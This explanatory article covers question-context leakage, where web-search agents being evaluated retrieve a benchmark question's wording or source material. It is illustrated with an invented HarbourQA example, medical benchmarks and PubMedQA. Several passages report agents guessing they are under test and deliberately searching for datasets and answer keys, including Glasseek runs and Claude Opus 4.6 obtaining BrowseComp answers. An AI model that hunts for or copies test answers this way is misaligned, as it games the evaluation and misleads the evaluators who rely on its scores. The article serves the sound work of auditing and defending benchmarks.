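# Question-context leakage: how search agents recover the original wording or source of benchmark questions

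## What question-context leakage is

Question-context leakage is a problem in testing AI systems that can search the web. It occurs when a system working on a test question retrieves a page that contains the question's exact wording, or the very specific material the question was based on, but not the answer marked as correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced the term in June 2026 in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*.

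Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare language models. A score is informative only if the model had to do the work the questions call for. That was easier to ensure when models answered without internet access. A model that can search may come across the test itself, because the questions, and the articles and exams they came from, are often online.

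### The search-and-visit loop

A search agent is a language model that repeatedly searches the web, opens pages and reasons before it answers. The long-running kind, which may spend tens of minutes on one task, goes by the name "deep research agent"; OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. According to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RE-TRAC*, most of these agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes out some reasoning, takes an action, receives an observation from outside and then reasons again. Wang and colleagues write the whole run on a question $q$ as

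$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \ldots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

where $\tau_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. The final action $a_T$ is the answer. The saved log of these steps is the search record.

Searching and visiting are the actions that matter for leakage. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how an open agent from Alibaba does both. The search tool sends one or more queries to Google and returns the top ten results for each, with their titles, short snippets and web addresses. The agent picks addresses from the list and passes them to the visit tool along with a goal, such as finding the date of a shipwreck. The tool fetches each page, and a second model condenses it to whatever is relevant to that goal. The agent reads only this extract, which can omit the sentence in which the page repeats the test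 question. The agent then uses a new name or date from the extract in its next query and repeats the process, making up to 128 tool calls per question in Alibaba's tests.

Under ReAct, the software appends each step to the model's next input. A page the agent opened on the third turn is therefore still in the input on the thirtieth, although Zhu and colleagues found that agents often forget their early plans as the input grows.

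### Where benchmark questions come from

Benchmark writers usually base their questions on source material. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 335 questions for search agents, annotators started from a recent and obscure event, such as one listed in a sports or earthquake database. They researched it on the web, then wrote a question that takes several steps to solve and a short reference answer. They also logged every page they visited so a second team could retrace the path and confirm that the answer satisfied each clue.

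The biomedical benchmark PubMedQA takes each question from the title of a research article, either verbatim or reworded (Jin, Dhingra and Liu, 2019). The marked answer is yes, no or maybe, and it summarises the conclusion of the article's abstract. The abstract remains publicly searchable in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. Other benchmarks reuse existing questions. MedQA compiles medical board exam questions, and Wang and colleagues note that exam-preparation sites, forums and social platforms frequently redistribute such material.

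A question's source document is the article, thread, exam page or report it came from, and it predates the benchmark. Once the benchmark is public, a second group of pages appears. The dataset gets a page on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub, third parties upload copies, papers print sample questions, and people paste questions into forums to ask for help. A search agent can find pages from either group.

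### Contamination in training and at search time

Researchers were worried about leaked tests before agents could search. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines contamination as exposure to benchmark data during training that distorts evaluation results. A model that has memorised test items scores well on them by recalling them. The survey ranks exposure to questions with their answers as the most severe kind, followed by exposure to the questions alone. *DCR* (2025) defines these two levels formally. The questions have leaked if the similarity between some training item $d$ and some test item $b$ reaches a threshold, $\mathrm{Sim}(d,b) \ge \theta$, and the answers have leaked too if the labels also match, $l_d = l_b$.

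Contamination of this kind is common. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of the model Llama 2 that found significant training contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The paper also argues that even benchmarks behind access controls can reach a model's training data indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output.

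Search-time contamination does not change the model's weights. It enters through one of the observations $o_t$ in the notation above, whereas memorised test items can affect the reasoning and actions from the first step. This makes it easier to investigate, because an auditor can look for the leaking page in the search record, block it and run the question again. There is no comparably simple way to remove a memorised item from a model.

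Writing a fresh test protects against memorisation but does little to prevent leakage through search. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in late 2025 that contamination can occur during an evaluation even when the benchmark is newer than the model. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every model its makers tested scored below 2% without search tools, so memory evidently helps little. But the dataset is on Hugging Face, where an agent with unrestricted search could in principle find it.

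*Glasseek* (2026), a paper on training and evaluating search agents, calls the two kinds internal and external leakage. In that paper, external leakage covers answers and solution artifacts that an agent retrieves from the web, so a page with only the question does not clearly fit either kind.

You can't tell from a score alone which kind of help a model had, or whether it had any. In the experiments behind *LiveBrowseComp*, one model answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an older search benchmark, with no tools and four attempts per question. Broad general knowledge may account for much of that figure, so it does not measure a leak of either kind. The same experiments traced where agents got the key information in their queries. For every model, more than half of the queries began from something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. A correct answer after a long search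 is therefore weak evidence that the search supplied it.

### The definition of 2025

The term "search-time contamination" comes from *Search-Time Data Contamination* by Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), who had found Hugging Face pages among the sources that search agents retrieved for benchmark questions. Under their definition, the retrieved material must contain clues about the question's answer, and it must contain them "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". Their abstract describes a narrower case, in which a source contains the test question or a near-duplicate alongside its answer. Their experiments measured answer leakage by counting Hugging Face copies of the benchmarks.

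Read strictly, the second condition excludes a question's original source, however much it helps the agent. A copy of the dataset meets the condition because it derives from the test. But if a question writer worked from a newspaper article, the article doesn't meet it, because the question derives from the article. Han and colleagues were aware of a similar problem. They remark that many datasets draw on online content and that question writers may have contributed to contamination unintentionally, but they did not account for this in the definition.

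A year later, Wang and colleagues restate the definition and add material "closely overlapping with" the evaluation set, which is broad enough to include older pages. They still require that the material reveal the answer, even though the agent sees no answer in two of the three levels of their own classification. It seems better to drop that requirement and define search-time contamination as retrieving, during the test, any material that derives from the test or closely overlaps with it.

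### One question at three levels

The three levels, from least to most severe, are metadata leakage, question-context leakage and answer leakage. An invented example shows how they differ. A benchmark called HarbourQA contains this question: "A port replaced its fog bell with a steam siren after a collier struck a mail boat. Two years later the council silenced the siren because one local business complained. What kind of business was it?" The benchmark's answer is "a dairy". The question writer worked from a two-part article in the newsletter of a local history society in the fictional town of Velmouth.

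The agent starts with the query "port fog bell replaced by steam siren after collier hit mail boat". One of the ten results has an address ending in "datasets/harbourqa-test". This is metadata leakage, because the search has returned an address that exposes the benchmark's name. The agent hasn't opened any results yet, and from the address it could infer at most that it is taking a test and where a copy might be. Wang and colleagues describe this level in two slightly different ways, once as a search directed toward benchmark material and once as a property of the returned addresses. The second description is safer because the search engine returned the dataset even though nothing in the agent's query was aimed at HarbourQA.

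Next the agent opens two pages. One is a homework forum thread where someone has pasted the question word for word and nobody has replied. The other is the first part of the newsletter article, which covers the collision and the new siren but ends before the complaints begin. Both are question-context leakage. The forum thread adds no new facts, but the newsletter gives the agent the town's name and a year, so it can now search for "Velmouth siren complaints 1889", which is far easier than its original search. As Wang and colleagues write, such context can narrow the search space and let an agent cut short the reasoning that the test was supposed to require.

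Finally, the agent opens the dataset page, which lists the question in one column and the answer, "a dairy", in the next. This is answer leakage, and the agent only has to copy what it finds.

Wang and colleagues define the levels for single steps, so one run can include all of them, as this one does. They also treat the two higher levels as conditional on the first, reasoning that an agent must have received a relevant address before it can open the page. The invented case suggests that this does not always hold. The newsletter's address would contain the society's name and an issue number but no mention of HarbourQA, and an agent could go straight to it. The levels rank how much a page exposes, and a run need not pass through them in order.

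The second part of the newsletter article is harder to classify. It mentions in ordinary prose that the owner of a dairy complained, so it contains the answer, but it has neither the test question nor a marked answer beside it, and Wang and colleagues' definition of answer leakage requires both. Whether the page counts as leaked context or as the result of competent research depends on what the test was for. Finding the newsletter is the task if HarbourQA tests web search, but the newsletter gives away the answer if HarbourQA is meant to test reasoning from the clues in the question. CAISI uses a similar criterion for what it calls solution contamination, where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and what a realistic setting would offer.

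### Recovered wording and recovered source

The forum thread and the first part of the newsletter both count as question-context leakage because the definition covers pages that contain either the exact phrasing of the question or its highly specific context. The thread repeats the question's words, while the newsletter is the source of the question and may share hardly any phrases with it.

An agent can recover a question's wording without its source, either from a dataset published without the answers or from a paper that prints sample questions. It can also recover the source without the wording, and some benchmark makers write questions in a way that makes this the more likely outcome. *LiveBrowseComp* required annotators to check that the answer did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text or any trivial rewording of it, which encourages them to word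 questions differently from their sources. Agents can also find the source alone when a benchmark consists of real past software bugs. CAISI found agents looking up later versions of the code that already contained the fix, and those pages need not mention the benchmark. In PubMedQA, by contrast, wording and source often coincide, because the article's title is the question.

The difference affects what a defence can block. Filtering out Hugging Face and every URL containing a benchmark's name would remove many copies of HarbourQA but not the Velmouth newsletter. Wang and colleagues found a real example in Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to draw on curated collections such as PubMed. It showed no answer leakage on a sample of exam questions from MedQA but did on PubMedQA, whose source documents are in the collection it searches. They conclude that the risk depends on how much the material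 an agent can search overlaps with the sources used to write the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues detect question-context leakage by measuring how much text a page shares with the question, a method that would catch the forum thread but miss the newsletter. Their figures for this level are therefore counts of recovered wording and don't show how often agents reach a source document worded differently from the question.

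## How an agent gets from a question to its source

A search agent can recover a question's wording or source only if some page still contains it and the agent's search tool covers that page. Public benchmarks usually have many such pages. Many are older than the benchmark, more appear after its release, and some exist only because people have run the benchmark.

### Pages older than the benchmark

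Exam questions are especially easy to find because students revise from past papers and share them. Of the six medical benchmarks that Wang and colleagues tested, MedQA takes its English questions from the licensing exam for doctors in the United States, and MedMCQA takes its questions from two entrance exams for postgraduate medicine in India. To flag search results that might lead to this material, the researchers compiled a list of web address patterns. The list covers exam-preparation sites such as MedicoApps, flashcard sites such as Quizlet and Cram, document-sharing sites such as Scribd, and homework sites such as Transtutors. Most of these sites exist to supply answers, so an agent that opens one will often find the answer along with the question. It finds only the question if nobody has replied or if the site shows solutions only to subscribers.

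Medbullets, another of the six, consists of 308 practice questions that MedBullets, a publisher of medical study material, posted on Twitter (now X) between April 2022 and December 2023. The address patterns for this benchmark also include question pages on the publisher's website and related Facebook pages. An agent could therefore come across a Medbullets question in several places without accessing the dataset.

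Other sources look less like test material because nothing on the page indicates that a benchmark uses it. The abstracts behind PubMedQA are ordinary scientific records. A benchmark made from past software bugs has its source in a project's issue tracker, the public list where users report faults and developers discuss them.

### Copies that appear after release

Benchmark questions spread beyond their dataset pages and copies of those pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes the blocklist that the company used when it tested the model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. A blocklist is a list of sites, addresses or words that an agent's search and page-reading tools refuse to return. Some of the 27 patterns cover entire websites, among them Hugging Face, the study sites Course Hero and Studocu, and Qiita, where Japanese programmers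 post technical notes. Others cover a single page, such as a post on X, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News or an article from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. Anthropic doesn't describe what these pages contain, but it would have little reason to block a single Hacker News thread unless someone had found exam questions or answers in it, so the list probably reflects leaks that had already come up.

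Research papers also spread questions, for instance when authors walk through one that their agent first got wrong. Wang and colleagues' patterns include the address of one paper only because it contains leaked questions. Issue trackers spread questions too, because users who report mistakes in a benchmark quote the questions concerned.

Search engines could find the wording of many test items well before agents did the searching. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) looked for items from six multiple-choice benchmarks by querying Bing and then Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. Depending on the benchmark, it found between 1% and 47% of the test set contaminated. These figures suggest how much anyone with a question's text and a search engine could find, but they concern possible contamination in training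 and don't show how often an agent would open one of the pages during a test. The searches cost about $900, or roughly $15 per thousand queries.

### Pages that testing leaves behind

Running a benchmark also adds pages to the web, because researchers publish their agents' search records so that others can check the results. A record normally contains the question, the agent's queries, the pages it opened and its final answer. Wang and colleagues recommend this openness because nobody can properly audit a commercial agent without it. They put the output of their own experiments on GitHub, one of the sites that their address patterns flag.

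Search agents can leave traces of their searches on the web, as Anthropic reported in a March 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, explains how this happens. Some online shops automatically create a permanent page for whatever a visitor types into the search box, and search engines can index that page. When agents work through the same test repeatedly, fragments of their searches end up in the addresses of these pages.

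Suppose an agent working on HarbourQA, the invented benchmark about the fog siren, types "steam siren collier mail boat dairy" into a shop's search box. The shop sells nothing relevant, but its site now has a page with those words in the address, which a later agent could find while searching for the same clues. According to the commentary, pages like this may not contain benchmark answers directly, but they can preserve an earlier agent's hypotheses, its breakdown of the problem, or its rewording of the question. That makes them closest to question-context leakage, although the words come from an agent rather than the question writer. The invented address does contain the right answer, but nothing marks it as right, and another agent might just as easily have left a wrong one, such as "brewery".

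"Stigmergic" is a term from biology for coordination through marks left in the environment, as when ants follow each other's scent trails. Whether agents coordinate this way is an open question. The commentary says Anthropic's post gives too little detail to tell whether agents that met these traces settled on the same search paths any faster than agents that didn't. It suggests running a benchmark's questions through the search boxes of such shops before release, then counting the new pages that appear over successive tests.

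### Searching for the clues

In the simplest case, an agent finds the source without looking for the test. The question writer took the clues from the source, and the agent turns those clues into queries, so the source is often among the best matches. In the HarbourQA example, the query about a fog bell, a steam siren and a collier can return the Velmouth newsletter because hardly any other page mentions all three.

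Agents find exam questions in a similar way. A medical question may describe one patient's age, symptoms and test results. An agent that searches for this combination is in effect searching for the question, since no textbook describes exactly that patient. In Wang and colleagues' example, Alibaba's agent found the marked answer on a page of the homework site Chegg, then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. This was answer leakage. If the page had shown the question without a solution, it would have been question-context leakage, and the agent would have reached it in the same way.

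Question writers can weaken this route by making the clues vaguer. *Glasseek* describes a system that produces training questions this way. It replaces recognisable names with descriptions that several things could fit, so only the combined clues identify the target. An agent with web access then attempts the question. If the agent succeeds in few turns, the system treats this as a possible shortcut and rewrites the clues that were too easy to search for.

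This protection weakens during a run, though, because once an agent has guessed the name behind one description, it can put that name in its next query. The search check that *LiveBrowseComp* required of its annotators is limited in the same way, since it covers roughly what an agent would see after its first query. By the fortieth query, the agent is searching for something much more specific.

It is hard to say how often agents reach a source like this. The audit in *Glasseek* flags a run only if the agent's requests match known benchmark names or hosting sites and a language model acting as judge finds that the retrieved text closely matches the question. An agent that opened the Velmouth newsletter would trigger neither check. Valyu's answer leakage on PubMedQA is still the clearest sign that agents do find source documents.

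### Searching for an exact phrase

When a phrase is in quotation marks, a search engine generally returns only pages that contain those exact words. This works well for finding copies of a question, but poorly for finding a source that uses different words. A search for "silenced the siren because one local business complained" would find the homework thread and the HarbourQA dataset page, but probably not the newsletter. Search engines also limit the length of a query, so long questions have to be searched in fragments. This limit also prevented the 2023 audit from covering benchmarks with long reading passages.

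*Glasseek* documents one such search in an appendix that presents nine runs, all of which exposed the agent to answers. Each run's log numbers every piece of reasoning, tool call and result as a separate event. At event 131, the agent concluded that its question was probably from a benchmark and decided to search for the exact text. It then searched Google for two phrases from the question, in quotation marks. The results included part of a dataset record that contained the marked answer, and the agent's final answer matched it.

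The agent had found the same answer in independent sources earlier in the run. As *Glasseek* points out, the case therefore shows that the agent deliberately searched for benchmark material, but not that the leaked answer caused its correct response.

It also shows that an agent can find an answer in the search results without opening a page. An auditor who read only the opened pages would have missed this case. Wang and colleagues tie question-context leakage and answer leakage to opened pages, but a search snippet can be long enough to contain the question, the answer or both.

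An identifier can lead an agent to a source, just as a quoted phrase can. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of 120 bugs in distributed systems, meaning software that runs on several machines at once. An agent receives evidence of the failure and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to work out the cause. In early experiments, the file paths in the agent's workspace contained the ID of the original bug report, which agents could use to look up the report. *DistDebug-Bench* reports that the search records showed agents searching for and retrieving the later code changes that fixed the bugs. A check for this answer leakage flagged 102 of 360 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The count covers every way of retrieving a fix, so it doesn't show how many agents used the ID.

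### Guessing that the question comes from a test

Many benchmark questions string together obscure clues and then ask for one short fact, so they don't resemble anything a person would ask. In two of the nine runs in *Glasseek*, the agent calls the question a "puzzle" in its reasoning and connects it with a dataset. An agent that suspects it is being tested can stop researching the question's subject and search for the test instead.

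In one run, the agent guessed at event 68 which benchmark its question belonged to and noted that the benchmark might include the correct answers. At event 89, it decided to look in the raw data file. By event 91, it had read the file and found its question there, with the answer.

More often, the suspicion seems to follow a search result. In five of the nine runs, the first reasoning that *Glasseek* quotes is a reaction to something the agent had already come across, such as a dataset entry, evaluation logs, a paper or a GitHub issue. An ordinary search had apparently brought up benchmark material by accident, which the agent then recognised and opened. In these runs, metadata leakage was enough to change what the agent was looking for, even though an address reveals little.

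The instructions an agent gives its page-reading tool also affect what the tool returns. As with Alibaba's agent, the tool in these runs can take a goal along with the page's address. In three of the nine runs, the agent wrote a goal that asked for the reference answer, or for the benchmark question together with any answer. If the tool returns only an extract that fits the goal, an agent that asks for the reference answer will get little else. In one of the three runs, a search result had already shown the labelled answer from a paper, and the agent opened the PDF and asked for it again.

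The best-known case is one of answer leakage and involves a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* that the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the marked answers.

*Glasseek* distinguishes between looking for an answer, seeing it and benefiting from it. In one run, the agent noticed a GitHub issue whose title suggested that an answer in BrowseComp might be wrong. It opened the issue, found a correction to the answer for its own question and repeated the correction in its reasoning. The judge still marked its final answer incorrect, and the published excerpts don't show why.

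All nine runs are examples of what *Glasseek* calls benchmark-answer hacking, so they are evidence of the routes agents take, but not of how often an agent finds only a question's wording or source. An agent looking for a dataset published without its labels would search the same way and find only the question.

### From one copy to the next

Finding one copy of a question can make others easier to find, because the copy may name the exam or dataset, link to the rest of the set, or supply a phrase for an exact search. In one run in *Glasseek*, the agent found a GitHub file containing another model's search record for the same question. It read GitHub's formatted version and then fetched the raw file, both of which contained the answer. At event 9 of another run, the agent opened a collection of evaluation logs on Hugging Face and found an earlier system's answer, along with data on whether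 it was correct.

Another agent's record can be more useful than an answer key because it may include the queries, evidence and reasoning. If someone published a record of the HarbourQA run with the answer, "dairy", removed, a later agent could still see which queries had worked and go straight to the Velmouth newsletter. This question-context leakage would be unusually helpful because the earlier agent had already ruled out the dead ends.

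Wang and colleagues estimated how often one kind of leak follows another on the medical benchmarks. They treated each turn of a run as a step in time and compared agents that had already retrieved the question's wording with agents that had not. The event they were waiting for was a page with both the question and its marked answer. Their method, a Cox proportional hazards model, is common in medical statistics, where the event might be a relapse. With one predictor, the model is

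$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta x(t)}$$

where $h(t)$ is the hazard, roughly the chance that the event happens at turn $t$ if it hasn't happened before. The predictor $x(t)$ is 0 until the agent first retrieves the wording and 1 from then on, and $h_0(t)$ is the hazard while it is 0. The hazard ratio $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which the hazard changes once the agent has the wording.

After question-context leakage, answer leakage became 2.50 times as likely at any given turn on MedMCQA, 2.95 times on MedQA, 3.51 times on the medical part of MMLU and 6.74 times on Medbullets. The Medbullets estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.46 to 18.50. For a subset of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the interval runs from 0.35 to 12.98, which is compatible with no effect.

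These ratios don't prove that the first page led to the second. If students copied one question to fifty websites and another to none, an agent would have many chances to find the first question, both with and without its answer, and no chance to find the second. This would produce a high hazard ratio even if no agent ever used one copy to find another, and the model as Wang and colleagues describe it has no term for how widely a question has spread. Agents did sometimes move from copy to copy in the *Glasseek* runs, but those runs don't show how much of the association this explains.

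### Longer searches and parallel agents

Every search is another chance to meet a leaking page. If each one has the same small probability $p$ of returning such a page, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one encounter in $n$ searches is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, ten searches give a probability of about 1%, and a hundred give about 9.5%. If four agents work on the same question and each makes a hundred searches, the probability rises to 33%. Real searches are not independent, since agents repeat themselves and their later queries include names missing from earlier ones. But the calculation shows how a page that almost never turns up in a short test can become a regular problem in a long one.

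Agents also tend to search longest on the hardest questions. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 use up to ten million tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, on each BrowseComp question. It used less than that on most questions, but the higher limit made a substantial difference on very hard ones.

Restarts have a similar effect. In the *Glasseek* evaluation, an agent that uses up 500 turns without answering starts again from scratch, for up to five attempts in total. If $e$ is the chance that an attempt runs out of turns, the expected number of attempts is $1 + e + e^2 + e^3 + e^4$, which is 1.25 when $e = 0.2$ and 3.4 when $e = 0.8$. The *Glasseek* evaluation filters out known leaks. Without that filter, agents would have the most chances to find a leaked page on the questions they struggle with most.

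Parallel agents make a search broader as well as longer. In Anthropic's multi-agent set-up, the orchestrator model has no search tool and can only assign work to subagents, which search, open pages and run code. Subagents with different assignments send different queries and so see different results. If any one of them finds a copy of the question, the leak can reach the orchestrator.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp fit this explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. In March 2026, the company reported that an improved detector had found "unintended solutions" to 11 of the 1,266 problems (0.87%) in the multi-agent test and 3 (0.24%) in the best-scoring single-agent test. These figures don't include agents that recovered only a question's wording or source.

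The 3 single-agent cases are ones that an earlier detector missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many that detector caught, so the full single-agent rate could be higher than 0.24%. For a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 multi-agent cases (0.87%) and 9 additional single-agent cases (0.71%), which is hardly a difference. The set-ups for Opus 4.6 also differed in their token limits and in how they managed long inputs. Without a count of the searches in each, it's impossible to separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of searching more.

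Leakage can depend more on how widely a benchmark has spread than on how long the agent searches. Alibaba's agent took an average of 14.2 turns per question on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam and 6.2 on the medical part of MMLU, which is four years older. Yet Wang and colleagues detected answer leakage on 3 of the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42 of the 544 from MMLU. The number of turns is also an imperfect measure of exposure to leaked answers, because an agent often stops searching soon after it finds one.

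## What the recovered context gives the agent, and when it is a shortcut

An agent that finds only a question's wording or its source still has to work out the answer. How hard that is depends on what is on the page it found.

### Fewer candidates

Many questions for search agents give an indirect description of something the agent must identify. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of such questions about Korea, uses two formats. A parallel-branching question lists several independent conditions, and only one thing satisfies all of them. A multi-hop question requires the agent to find one fact before it can look for the next. The benchmark's verified subset has 140 parallel-branching questions and 160 multi-hop ones.

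Suppose a parallel-branching question asks for one paper out of 1,000,000, and each clue rules out nine-tenths of the remaining papers. The first clue leaves 100,000 papers, and the agent needs six clues to identify the right one. Now suppose it finds a forum thread containing the same question. No reply gives the answer, but one points out that the paper must come from a certain workshop on harbour acoustics, which published 50 papers. The agent now needs only two clues, because the first cuts the 50 papers to 5 and the second identifies the right one.

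Information theory measures this kind of help in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities, so a page that cuts the candidates from $N$ to $n$ provides

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

bits. Picking one paper out of a million takes $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$ bits, and each clue provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$. The thread provides $\log_2 20{,}000 \approx 14.3$ bits, or as much as 4.3 clues. The agent has 72% of the information it needs, though nobody has told it the answer.

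The thread may save more than 72% of the effort, because an agent can check every paper on a short list. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), a paper that builds a Wikipedia version of BrowseComp, points out that BrowseComp's answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Some clues, such as "the second author trained as a biologist", are useless as search terms but easy to check against a given paper. An agent can't check a million papers this way, but it can check 50, and if it opens them in random order, it will need to open 25.5 of them on average to find the right one. That is well within the 128 tool calls Alibaba allowed its agent per question.

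The calculation treats the clues as independent, but real clues overlap. Papers about foghorns usually mention ships, so a clue about ships rules out few of them. The calculation also assumes that the right paper is among the 50. If the reply names the wrong workshop, the agent gets an equally short list without the right paper on it.

### Steps, premises and vocabulary

The source of a multi-hop question can supply facts from the middle of the chain. In the HarbourQA example, the first part of the newsletter names the port. Suppose a question has four steps and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes all four 24% of the time. If the source supplies the first two, the agent needs only the last two, and its success rate rises to 49%.

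The source may also reveal how the question writer was thinking. When several clues come from the same paragraph of an article, the answer is probably near them. A record of the writer's research, such as the page logs that annotators kept for *LiveBrowseComp*, would reveal more, because it would show an agent which facts to look up and in what order, even with the last page missing.

Some questions leave out a premise the agent needs. A copied question may be missing the table or image that went with the original, or a word may have two meanings. The person who posted the HarbourQA question on the homework forum might mention that the "port" is on a river. That wouldn't identify the business that complained, but it would keep the agent from running thirty queries about seaside towns.

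Sources also supply vocabulary. Question writers often avoid the usual name for a thing because it would make the search too easy. A question might mention "a fog signal that forces air through a slotted piston", for example, where the source says "diaphone". A search for "diaphone" leads to specialist pages that a search for the description might miss. Even a general category can help. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* uses the categories of Wikipedia pages because BrowseComp-style questions often describe their targets indirectly.

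Finally, a source can link to a page that does contain the answer, which may be a copy of the dataset or an ordinary article.

### PubMedQA and the boundary with answer leakage

An article that gives the answer in prose falls somewhere between question-context leakage and answer leakage. Every PubMedQA question comes from such an article. Jin and colleagues built the dataset from PubMed articles whose titles are questions and whose abstracts have separate headings for methods, results and conclusions. The model receives the question with everything in the abstract before the conclusion as context. The conclusion, from which the yes, no or maybe label comes, is the "long answer". The model can train on it but doesn't receive it in the test.

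An invented article might be titled "Does evening honey shorten coughs in lighthouse keepers?" In its results, coughs lasted 7.9 days with honey and 8.1 days without (p = 0.64), and its conclusion is that honey made no difference. A model taking the test is given the title and results and has to infer "no" from the numbers. But anyone who looks up the article on PubMed sees the whole abstract, including the conclusion.

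Jin and colleagues measured how much the conclusion helps people. Two annotators with medical training labelled each question, one with the conclusion and one without, then settled the final labels by discussing any disagreements. On the 500 test questions, the annotator who saw the conclusions matched the final labels 90.4% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other. These figures are rough because each comes from one person, who also helped settle the final labels. The researchers also tested BioBERT, a language model of the time. After similar training on both versions of the task, it scored 80.8% with the conclusions, a setting they call "reasoning-free", and 66.9% with the context alone.

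PubMedQA also includes 211,300 training questions, generated automatically by turning titles that were statements into questions. Many of these give away even more, because the original title states the answer. If the honey article were titled "Evening honey does not shorten coughs in lighthouse keepers", the question would be the same as before and the label would be "no". An agent could read the answer in the search results without opening a page. PubMedQA uses these questions only to develop models, so they don't affect test scores.

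Wang and colleagues classify PubMed abstracts inconsistently. They give the original article behind a question as an example of question-context leakage. They also instruct the judge model, which decides whether a page leaks an answer, to treat literature that helps an agent deduce the answer as legitimate unless the page pairs the exact question with the exact answer. Yet they counted Valyu's results on PubMedQA as answer leakage. They report a rate of 78% in the main text but 65 of 100 questions in the appendix, and they don't explain the difference.

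Some retrieved abstracts have the benchmark question as their title and the answer in their last sentence. Retrieving one is technically question-context leakage, because the answer isn't labeled, but in practice it is much closer to answer leakage, since the agent only has to turn one sentence into yes, no or maybe. Leak counts for such a benchmark should report these pages separately.

An experiment by Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, also shows the value of the specific article. They removed the context from the 500 PubMedQA test questions, so models had to find the evidence themselves. The system ran a single automatic search for each question, whereas an agent searches repeatedly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now long out of date, scored 36.0% without any search and 67.2% with PubMed abstracts. When it could search only textbooks,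 Wikipedia or StatPearls, a clinical reference work, it scored between 22% and 31%. General medical knowledge evidently could not replace the abstract behind the question, which the search system ranked first for 79.6% of the questions.

The 31-point gain overstates how useful the abstracts were. The right answer to 55.2% of the test questions is "yes", so always answering "yes" would have beaten GPT-3.5 without search by 19 points. The model may have answered "maybe" too often when it had no evidence. With PubMed, it scored only 12 points higher than always answering "yes" would have.

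On MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, search made little difference. With all four collections available, GPT-3.5 rose from 65.0% to 66.6%, and the stronger GPT-4 fell slightly from 84.0% to 82.8%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that passages that help with exam questions are hard to retrieve. The collections held medical literature and reference works, not exam-preparation sites, so these changes are roughly the effect of legitimate reading on these models' scores.

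### What the test is for

Recovering a question's context is not always cheating. CAISI uses that word for solution contamination and for grader gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to earn marks without doing the task as intended. Finding an unanswered homework thread is neither, because the thread doesn't reveal a solution and the scoring works as it should. "Cheating" also suggests that the agent broke a rule, but an ordinary search can return the thread without the agent looking for it.

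When an agent recovers a question's context, its score is still valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it. According to CAISI, an evaluation measures what it should only if its tasks and scoring capture the evaluator's intent.

In a test of browsing, evaluators want to measure how well an agent finds the source. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's question writers made the questions hard to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify, and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) tests a similar skill with LitQA2. The 248 multiple-choice questions in LitQA2 require retrieval from the scientific literature, so it would make no sense to penalise an agent for finding the right paper.

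Even so, an agent can take a shortcut in a browsing test. An agent that finds the Velmouth newsletter has done the task in HarbourQA, but if it gets the same fact from a copy of HarbourQA, its answer doesn't show evaluators whether it could research another port. Anthropic makes this distinction on BrowseComp, counting answers from leaked material as "unintended solutions".

In a test of reasoning, an agent can use a question's source instead of doing the reasoning itself. Suppose an exam question describes a 52-year-old glassblower with pale fingertips and trouble swallowing, and asks which of five options is the best next step. The student is meant to work out what connects the symptoms, then decide what to do. On an exam forum, other students have discussed this same patient and ruled out three of the options, but they can't agree on the last two. An agent that reads the thread and guesses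 between those two has a 50% chance of being right, up from 20%, even though the students did most of the reasoning.

Han and colleagues give three reasons why tests like this don't measure search, even when the agent has a search tool. Test makers usually write or adapt questions so that a model has to reason. The answers generally don't depend on recent or hard-to-find information. The scoring doesn't measure how well an agent searches, learns from what it finds and uses what it learns. A correct answer counts the same whether the agent worked out the diagnosis or found the glassblower on a forum.

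### What users want, and what a score should predict

One objection is that evaluators are asking agents to be less useful than they could be. A doctor who asks whether honey helps coughs would want to see the study and its conclusion, and would be annoyed if the agent ignored the conclusion and reanalyzed the raw numbers. An engineer with a faulty program would want the corrected version. Han and colleagues say that people mainly use search agents to find up-to-date information and to research topics in depth, and they recommend benchmarks designed for information seeking over general tests of reasoning.

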